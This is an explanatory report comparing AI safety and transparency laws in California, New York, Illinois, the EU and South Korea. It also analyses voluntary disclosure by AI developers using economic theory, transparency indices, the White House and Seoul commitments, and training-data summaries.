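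California's and New York's requirements differ slightly in wording, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the required frameworks identical. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York's wording might give officials grounds to object to a vague framework.

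New York also has a dedicated regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider extra reporting requirements, including more information after an incident, so companies' duties could grow without a new statute. Companies also need the office's agreement to use an alternative schedule for the summaries on internal use, whereas in California they specify one themselves.

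Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The deadline is still 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent danger to life. Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first.

Unlike SB 53, New York's law requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them and renew it every two years. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. A company that operates a frontier model in the state without a current statement can be fined $1,000 a day. Large developers also share the cost of running the office.

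Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which repeats most of the common text, including the 72-hour deadline and the higher fine for repeat violations, and adds a compulsory annual audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted documents, though the developer can require auditors to read them on its premises and take no copies.

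Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must describe any material failure to comply, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the auditor reached its conclusions. The auditor does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the audits check companies against their own standards. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer with a loosely worded framework. New York initially passed a similar audit requirement but removed it after months of negotiation in which the industry was heavily involved.

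The Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must have an ownership statement on file, but the framework and the audits do not become compulsory until 1 January 2028. The clauses on release reports and incidents give no later date, so those duties appear to start in 2027. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their release reports in a machine-readable format, which should make the summaries easier to compare.

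California has since passed SB 813, which provides for independent verification organisations that can assess AI systems, according to the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law does not require frontier developers to hire one of these organisations.

KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the shared requirements could become a de facto national standard because the same large companies operate in all three states. A company could write one framework for all three and follow the shortest deadline for each kind of report.

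### US federal law in December 2026

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires frontier developers to publish a safety framework or a report on each new model. An executive order from President Biden had required developers of the largest models to report safety test results to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. General laws still apply, including the ban on deceptive commercial practices, which can cover false claims about a product's safety.

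The administration prefers that the industry regulate itself. Executives from leading AI companies endorsed that approach at a meeting with Trump in late September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Trump has also issued an executive order opposing state regulation of AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so SB 53 remains in force, though it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Congress is considering bills that would create national duties, but none has become law.

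Under all three state laws, state officials can designate a federal law or guidance document with incident reporting rules at least as strict as the state's own, and a developer can then follow the federal rules instead. In Illinois, the federal rules would also have to include comparable audits.

### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The EU later amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 and gave the European Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The amendments did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission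 has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

These rules apply much more widely than the American ones. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ operations to train it and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. That threshold is a thousandth of California's, and there is no minimum revenue. What a provider must disclose depends on who receives the information.

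The AI Office can request technical documentation covering the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the provider trained and tested it, where the data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training used. Leading developers keep some of these facts out of their system cards. National authorities can also request the documentation when they need it for their own supervision.

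**Business customers** who build the model into their own products must receive enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. This group would include a company that builds triage software on a general-purpose model, but not the hospital that buys the software, which would depend on what the company passed on.

**The public** gets a summary of the content used for training. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

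Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip the first two sets of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. The act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

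Companies must disclose more to regulators under EU law than under California law, but California requires them to publish more about safety. According to UC Davis' *How Does Presidential Order on AI Regulation Affect States?*, the AI Act does not require companies to publish their safety protocols. European journalists may therefore be able to read a developer's framework because of California's law.

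### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act states these duties in general terms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the AI Office that it complies by some other adequate means.

The Code has three chapters. The first, on transparency, contains a standard documentation form that marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or business customers. Signatories also agree to answer customers' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. The second chapter covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with systemic risk. Like SB 53, it calls for a framework for the company and a report on each model.

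Signatories to the Code send their framework and model report to the AI Office, and publish summaries of them only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The model report must explain why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also generally draw on independent external evaluations, whereas SB 53 requires only a summary of how far outsiders took part. *LawAI research notes II*, a memo comparing the Code with earlier versions of the state bills, treats the model report as the natural core document for a company that has to satisfy several regimes.

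The Code also sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A signatory must therefore report a theft of weights to the EU within five days even if it injures nobody, whereas California does not require companies to report such a theft.

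By August 2025 the Code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the AI Act is aimed at ordinary people, and applies to AI systems regardless of how much computation went into them. It contains four duties:

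- Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format.
- Organisations that use AI to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits must tell the people exposed to it.
- Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The same goes for AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

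These duties began on 2 August 2026, with one exception. Providers of content generators already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start machine-readable marking, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That grace period has only just ended. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the Commission has published guidelines on Article 50 and that there is a voluntary code on marking content.

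This kind of notice is easy to understand but gives people very little information. A patient who learns that a chatbot is answering can ask for a nurse, but still doesn't know how often the chatbot is wrong.

Breaches of Article 50 or the general-purpose model duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. For a company with turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million.

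### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires notices like those in Article 50 and imposes safety duties for very large models. Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI, or "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and hiring. They must also label generated content and make the label on a deepfake clear to the people who see it.

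Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California, must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require them to publish a framework.

The government can fine a company up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, for failing to notify users, failing to appoint a required local representative or ignoring an official order to correct a violation. It promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a global developer, being ordered to correct a violation probably matters far more than the fine.

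### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who is covered | Public | Confidential | When it is due | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Framework, reasons for material changes, release report | Summaries on internal use, incident reports | In force since 1 January 2026. Report at release; reasons in 30 days; internal use every three months; incidents in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | $1 million per violation |
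| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed ownership statements | As in California | From 1 January 2027. Incidents in 72 hours, or 24 if life is at risk; ownership statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in New York, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | As in California, plus the unredacted audit report | From 1 January 2027; framework and annual audit from 1 January 2028. Incidents as in New York | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
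| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training content | Technical documentation for the AI Office, information for business customers, incident reports | Since 2 August 2025; older models by 2 August 2027. Incidents without undue delay, or in 2 to 15 days under the Code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
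| EU, Article 50 | Providers and users of chatbots, content generators and certain other systems | Notices, labels, machine-readable marks | None | Since 2 August 2026; marking by older generators since 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Companies offering AI products or services; safety duties from 10²⁶ operations | Notices and labels | Results of safety measures, for the ministry | Since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least a year | 30 million won |

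## Why companies disclose voluntarily, and how much they have disclosed

Many AI companies published model cards and safety policies before any law required them to. Customers and governments asked for the information, and a reputation for openness may help a company hire researchers. Economists have described a more general pressure to disclose, in which a company that stays silent loses money because buyers assume the worst about it. If that pressure were strong enough, disclosure laws would be largely unnecessary. In AI, the pressure seems to work for information that helps sell a model and much less well for other information.

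### Unravelling

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that, under certain conditions, every firm except the worst will voluntarily reveal the quality of its product. Economists call this unravelling.

Suppose five firms sell products of quality 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each firm knows its own quality. Buyers know the five values but not which firm has which, and they pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can prove its quality or say nothing, but it cannot lie.

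If all five firms stay silent, buyers pay the average, which is 60. The firm at 100 loses 40 by staying silent, so it discloses. Buyers then know that the best firm has left the silent group, so they will pay only 50 for a product from the remaining four. The firm at 80 would lose 30 at that price, so it discloses too, and the same reasoning then applies to the next-best firm, and so on.

| Firms still silent | Price a silent firm gets | Price the best of them gets by disclosing | The same, minus a cost of 15 |
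|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60 | 100 | 85 |
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 80 | 65 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| 20, 40 | 30 | 40 | 25 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

When disclosure is free, firms keep disclosing down the table until only the firm at 20 is left. That firm has nothing to gain by disclosing, but others can already infer its position from its silence.

The last column shows what happens if disclosure costs each firm 15. A firm of quality *q* now discloses only if *q* − 15 is more than the price it would get by staying silent. The firms at 100, 80 and 60 still gain by disclosing. The firm at 40 would keep 25 if it disclosed and 30 if it did not, so it stays silent, as does the firm at 20. Buyers cannot tell these two firms' products apart and pay 30 for either. If disclosure cost more than 40, even the best firm would not disclose first.

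Whether firms disclose also depends on how suspicious buyers are. If buyers assumed from the start that any silent firm was the worst one and offered it only 20, the firm worth 40 would do better to pay the 15 and disclose.

### How well the conditions fit AI

Unravelling requires buyers to notice when a firm stays silent and draw the right conclusion. Suppose disclosure is free, but buyers keep paying 60 for any product whose quality they don't know. Then only the firms at 80 and 100 gain by disclosing. The firms at 20 and 40 stay silent and sell for more than their products are worth.

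In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough when they heard nothing. Senders took advantage of this. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and on average their predictions were accurate.

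The result applies to people who do not get repeated feedback. Receivers might become warier if they regularly found out what senders had withheld, but AI buyers seldom do. A hospital that buys a triage model with no published error rate may never learn what the rate was. But a hospital can ask for the error rate in its bid documents and see which companies don't answer. Someone choosing a chatbot on their phone is unlikely to do this. We might therefore expect companies that sell mainly to other businesses to disclose more.

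Buyers also need to be able to check claims, since the theory assumes that firms cannot lie. AI developers mostly test their own models, and outsiders often cannot repeat the tests. Even an honest high score may mislead if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may only have memorised the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

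The third condition is that disclosure takes little effort and carries little risk. Writing a model card does take little effort, about 40 minutes per card in the Hugging Face experiment. The greater burden is the risk that rivals will copy a training method or that rights holders will sue over training data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case. A developer might therefore decide to say nothing about its training data even if the data is respectable.

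The five-firm example contains two more assumptions that fit AI badly. One is that each firm knows its own quality. A developer that has never run a test has no result to publish, so when a developer publishes nothing, buyers cannot be sure whether it got a bad result or never ran the test.

Companies also have more reason to disclose a quality that buyers will pay for. People will pay more for a model that writes better code, but they have less reason to pay more for one that is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon, because nearly all of that benefit goes to other people. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers.

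### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The most systematic record of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers based mainly at Stanford University have published since 2023. It consists of 100 indicators, each worth one point. Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of an adequate answer.

In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, including data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its design, its risks and the tests its developer ran. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the developer enforces its rules. Individual indicators cover the five largest sources of public data, the pay and location of the workers who produced training data, and the water used in training.

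Companies mostly earn points for disclosing what they do, whether or not it is admirable. A developer that disclosed enormous water consumption would score higher on that item than one that used little water but gave no figure. A high score is therefore evidence of openness, but only weak evidence of whether the model is safe.

| Edition | Companies | Mean score | Highest score | Source of the information |
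|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public material that the researchers found |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers compiled the other six |

As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is still the latest. Its scores predate California's law and mostly reflect what companies chose to publish.

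### Why the yearly averages are hard to compare

Changes in method account for some of the sharp rise in mean scores in 2024 and the sharp fall that followed. In 2023 the researchers counted only what companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies for reports, which could include information that had not been public before. In 2025 they added indicators on topics such as how developers acquire data and made several others harder to satisfy, so a company that disclosed the same facts in both years could score lower in 2025.

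The mix of companies also changed in 2025. The four newcomers all scored low, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without them, the mean would have been about 49.

Still, changes in scoring do not explain all of the decline. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used for training and how much carbon this had emitted, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these.

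Meta's score fell by 29 points, about half its 2024 total, and Mistral's fell by 37, more than two-thirds of its total. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered its score, since Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. But Anthropic also stopped submitting a report, and its score fell by only five points. OpenAI lost 14 points, while Writer and IBM improved.

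### Who discloses most, and about what

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, the highest score in the index's history. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78. Seven companies in the middle, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, averaged 36, and the bottom three averaged 15. The top three account for much of the overall mean, though most people have never used a chatbot from any of them. The other ten companies averaged about 30.

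Those top three and Amazon are the four companies that sell mainly to businesses. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), they earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine companies for disclosures about data, computing and other inputs. This fits the idea that business customers ask questions and notice when information is missing. But four companies are a small sample, and Amazon's overall score was middling, so selling to businesses does not guarantee openness.

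Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. They are the only companies in it that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. In terms of the five-firm example, withholding information hurts a company less once it has disclosed about as much as its rivals.

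Companies that let anyone download their models scored higher on average than those that did not, but scores within the first group varied widely. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models are far more influential, averaged 30.

Across the industry, companies disclosed the least about training data, the computing power used for training, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on basic model information, which includes size and architecture. Developers disclosed more about test results, but often left out the details an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

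Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on many of these subjects. The reasons probably vary by subject. Information about training data can help plaintiffs suing the developer, and information about computing can help its competitors. The risks of publishing usage figures are less obvious, but few customers would choose a model because its developer published them.

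### What companies revealed when researchers asked

The 2024 edition is the best evidence in favour of voluntary reporting. When the researchers asked for reports, 14 companies agreed, and they released new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators each. Every company that had also appeared in 2023 published something new. Roughly half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer came from new information.

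Some of the disclosures were substantial. Several companies disclosed for the first time how much computation and what hardware they had used. Others explained how they enforced their rules for users, or clarified that they had not employed people to create training data. Companies also set up internal procedures for answering the questions, which may have made later answers easier to produce.

Companies made these new disclosures within seven months of the first edition, without legislation requiring them. The disclosures also account for most of the apparent progress that year. If each newly covered indicator earned a point, the mean score without them would have been about 41, only slightly above the 2023 mean of 37.

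A voluntary scheme can also show lawmakers what disclosure is feasible. In 2023 the highest-scoring company satisfied only 54 of the index's indicators, but 82 were satisfied by at least one company. This makes it harder to argue that such disclosures are impossible, though a company with different products or legal risks might still find them burdensome. Wan and colleagues report that the EU drew on the index when it wrote the AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models.

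The weakness is that companies can stop answering. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025.

### The White House commitments

Governments have also asked companies to make voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven developers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made eight such commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing, security, labelling AI-generated content and public reporting. They remained in place after Biden's executive order on AI ended.

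Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately. They agreed 76% of the time and settled the other cases in discussion with their colleagues. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to work on "protecting children".

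The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies averaged 92% on the four indicators for labelling synthetic audio and images, partly because several did not make models that produce either and got the points automatically. Without those indicators, the overall mean drops to roughly 47%.

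In another respect, the scoring may be harsh, because except on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof that they kept their commitments. At least ten of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The average was 17% or 23%, depending on which of the paper's two scores for Palantir is used. Some of the companies that scored zero may have had good security that they sensibly did not disclose, and some barely develop models.

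Public reporting is therefore the fairest test, and companies averaged 64% on it. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations, and seven reported on risks to society. This largely fits the unravelling theory. Buyers pay for capabilities, so a company that didn't report them would look weak, but it may lose very few sales by not reporting its safety tests.

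Even a perfect score would not have shown that the commitments changed anything, because some companies might have published the same information anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name specific goals, state what evidence would count as meeting them, and require companies to report their progress, perhaps after six months. They point to an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments beside the actions it has taken.

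### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and later signatories brought the total to 20. These commitments were more demanding than the White House ones. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

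The Seoul commitments also had a deadline, which *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) gives as the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. About a week later, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original 16 companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had fallen short of at least one part of the commitments.

By December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 12 published frameworks. Six signatories had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had not said how it would manage severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) likewise reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had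 failed to publish a framework.

IBM is on that list even though it had the best score in the transparency index. The index is based on disclosure of facts about data, computing and use, while the Seoul commitments call for a plan to handle severe risks, so a company can be very open about one and say little about the other.

A company could also publish a framework that committed it to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

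Many of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, although defining what level of risk is intolerable was central to the Seoul promise. Several companies judged their risks relative to their competitors', which could allow standards to slip across the industry without anyone breaking a commitment.

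Stelling and colleagues accept that a young industry may score poorly against nuclear operators and airlines, which have had decades to develop their practices. They also graded what companies wrote, and a company's actual conduct could be better or worse. But a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could strengthen their frameworks considerably without inventing anything new.

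### Late and missing reports

Some of the clearest failures to disclose concern individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and described it as its most capable model yet. On 2 April it told Fortune that a model card was "forthcoming", but *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that there was still no card a week later. Google had promised the White House a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art, which almost certainly included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, serious limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing.

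Earlier that year, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, and published its system card weeks later. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI released Grok 4 in July without a system card. xAI had not made the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones.

Lateness matters because a report is most useful when people are deciding whether and how to use a model. By the time a card appears several weeks later, businesses may have already built products on the model, and any warning will be harder to act on.

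Companies can also argue that a commitment does not cover a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. *Lacking AI safety net, some powerful models come with trust issues*, an article on the technology site Techstrong.ai, quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model". The White House commitments OpenAI signed in July 2023 may have allowed this, because they applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's existing frontier, and nobody was responsible for deciding which models those were. The Seoul commitments allowed companies to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit.

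A less obvious gap involves the expensive "Pro" versions of OpenAI's models, which appear to run the same underlying model several times and select the best answer. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, its system card covered the standard "Thinking" version but not GPT-5.4 Pro. In a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a colleague argue that Pro was probably the best system in the world at the time for several tasks with dangerous uses, including some biological research. They could find no public safety tests of it, though they thought it very unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk.

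OpenAI had a reason for treating some earlier Pro models this way. It referred o3-pro readers to the o3 card because the underlying model was the same, and it considered the standard GPT-5's results a good guide to the Pro version's. But it tested GPT-5's Pro version separately on biology, because the extra computation could improve its performance and the model was already close to a danger threshold. The standard version's results may therefore not always be enough. After o3-pro's release, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that if OpenAI skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should say so.

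Mahajan and a colleague noticed the missing card by accident, after spending $6,000 running a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro when they had meant to use the standard version. They later learned that other people had raised the issue with earlier models. Both work on AI safety, and they were embarrassed to have taken so long to notice. Ordinary customers are even less likely to notice a missing card, which is a serious problem for any theory that relies on buyers to penalize companies for not disclosing.

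Safety reports are the exception in China. China Economic Review (2026) describes, in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run other tests that they kept private. The total also includes years when safety reports were rarer everywhere, and probably many minor versions, since it averages 95 releases per company. A count limited to recent flagship models would be a fairer comparison with the American cases.

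In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its new Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had published a system card for GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, whereas a company that missed a report in early 2025 risked little more than bad publicity.

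## Training data summaries: what a published summary can settle

Training data is one of the subjects AI companies disclose least about. California's AB 2013 and Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act now require developers to publish a summary of the data used to train a model. Lawmakers wanted the summaries to help consumers choose products and to help authors, artists and other rights holders enforce their rights. Readers can learn from a summary what kinds of data a developer used and sometimes where the data came from, but rarely whether it included a particular book, photograph or medical record.

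### California's twelve items

AB 2013's first deadline was 1 January 2026. The law covers generative AI systems that developers have released to Californians since the start of 2022, free or paid, with no minimum for computation or revenue. Anyone who substantially modifies another company's model also counts as a developer, so the law firm Goodwin (2026) advises companies well beyond the large AI laboratories to check whether the law applies to them. The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to the federal government. It also doesn't count a hospital's medical staff as members of the public, so a triage model made solely for them would need no summary.

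The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) lists twelve items for the developer's website:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, and their types
- whether the datasets include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
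- whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
- the period of collection and the dates of first use
- whether the developer used synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real data

Several of these need only a yes or no, and the number of data points can be a general range. The law prescribes no format and names no agency to enforce it. An earlier draft required more, but Shen and colleagues describe how legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" after opponents complained about trade secrets and vague definitions.

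### The EU's template

In the EU, providers must summarize their training data using the standard form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), even for free and open-source models. A provider must publish the summary by the time it puts the model on the EU market, and update it if it later trains the model on significant new data.

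| Type of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, general description of the others |
| Commercially licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites copied by a crawler | The crawler's name and behaviour, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
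| User data | Whether the provider trained on it, and which services it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |

The form also covers the total amount of data, in three very broad bands, and the steps the provider took to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. Smaller companies may list fewer domains. *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that nobody was sure whether the 10% applied to each medium separately or to all media combined.

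The thresholds matter a great deal to authors. A public dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its kind used to train the model. Suppose a developer used public text datasets totalling 10 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). A collection of 200,000 books, at 130,000 tokens each, would come to 26 billion tokens, or 0.26% of the total. The developer could cover the collection in a general description without naming it.

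### Three gaps

Shen and colleagues explain why summaries like these may not achieve what lawmakers want. They begin with the specification gap, the mismatch between a law's aim and the information it requires. AB 2013's sponsor, Jacqui Irwin, wanted consumers to "better evaluate if they have confidence in the AI system", according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. But a consumer who learns that a chatbot's training data contained copyrighted text and trillions of tokens still knows little about whether its answers are good.

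The enforcement gap is the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and what they accurately disclose. A company might publish nothing or publish something false, and false statements are much harder to catch. Nobody can tell by questioning a chatbot whether its maker licensed a dataset or obtained people's consent. Shen and colleagues compare the situation with US food labels, which regulators seldom check.

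Even accurate information may fail to change anything (the outcome gap). For a summary to make a difference, readers have to understand it and have another product to switch to, and the company has to respond by improving its practices. Alternatives are scarce because most developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. The company may also respond in the wrong way. When US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient because over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Similarly, a developer can declare that its data "may include" everything the law mentions.

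### From descriptions to full access

Shen and colleagues distinguish several levels of data transparency and identify which level each of the laws' aims requires, to show how far the laws fall short of those aims.

| Level | What an outsider gets | A question it can answer | Do the two laws require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Sources, licensing, collection, processing | Did the developer train on users' conversations? | Yes, in part |
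| Membership access | A yes or no about a given item | Did the developer use my book? | No |
| Samples | Part of the data | Are older patients well represented? | No |
| Full access | All of the data | What did the developer leave out of its summary? | No |

Descriptions reveal the least about a company's methods, yet the laws do not require a full description. For example, neither law requires a developer to say how much it paid the people who labelled its data.

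A hospital worried that a triage model works badly for older patients would learn more from separate error rates for each age group than from a large random sample of the training records. Even if the sample contains few older patients, the developer can give them extra weight during training, and a model can turn out biased even when its training data is representative.

### An author looks for a book

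Suppose a novelist wants to know whether OpenAI used her book to train GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. She reads OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems. In it, OpenAI says that its data includes "data that may be protected by copyright". She learns almost nothing from this, because copyright arises automatically when someone writes something, so any large collection of modern text will contain plenty of copyrighted work.

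OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the EU document, is more helpful. In it, OpenAI names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that anyone can download, but doesn't specify which editions it used. If it had, the novelist could have searched them for her text. Naming a public dataset precisely comes close to giving membership access to that part of the data, although the developer may have filtered out some pages before training.

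The list of crawled domains could have given her another lead. A website hosting thousands of pirated books would probably rank in the top 10% of domains by amount of content, and she could check whether her book was among them. But OpenAI lists kinds of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services", where the template calls for domain names.

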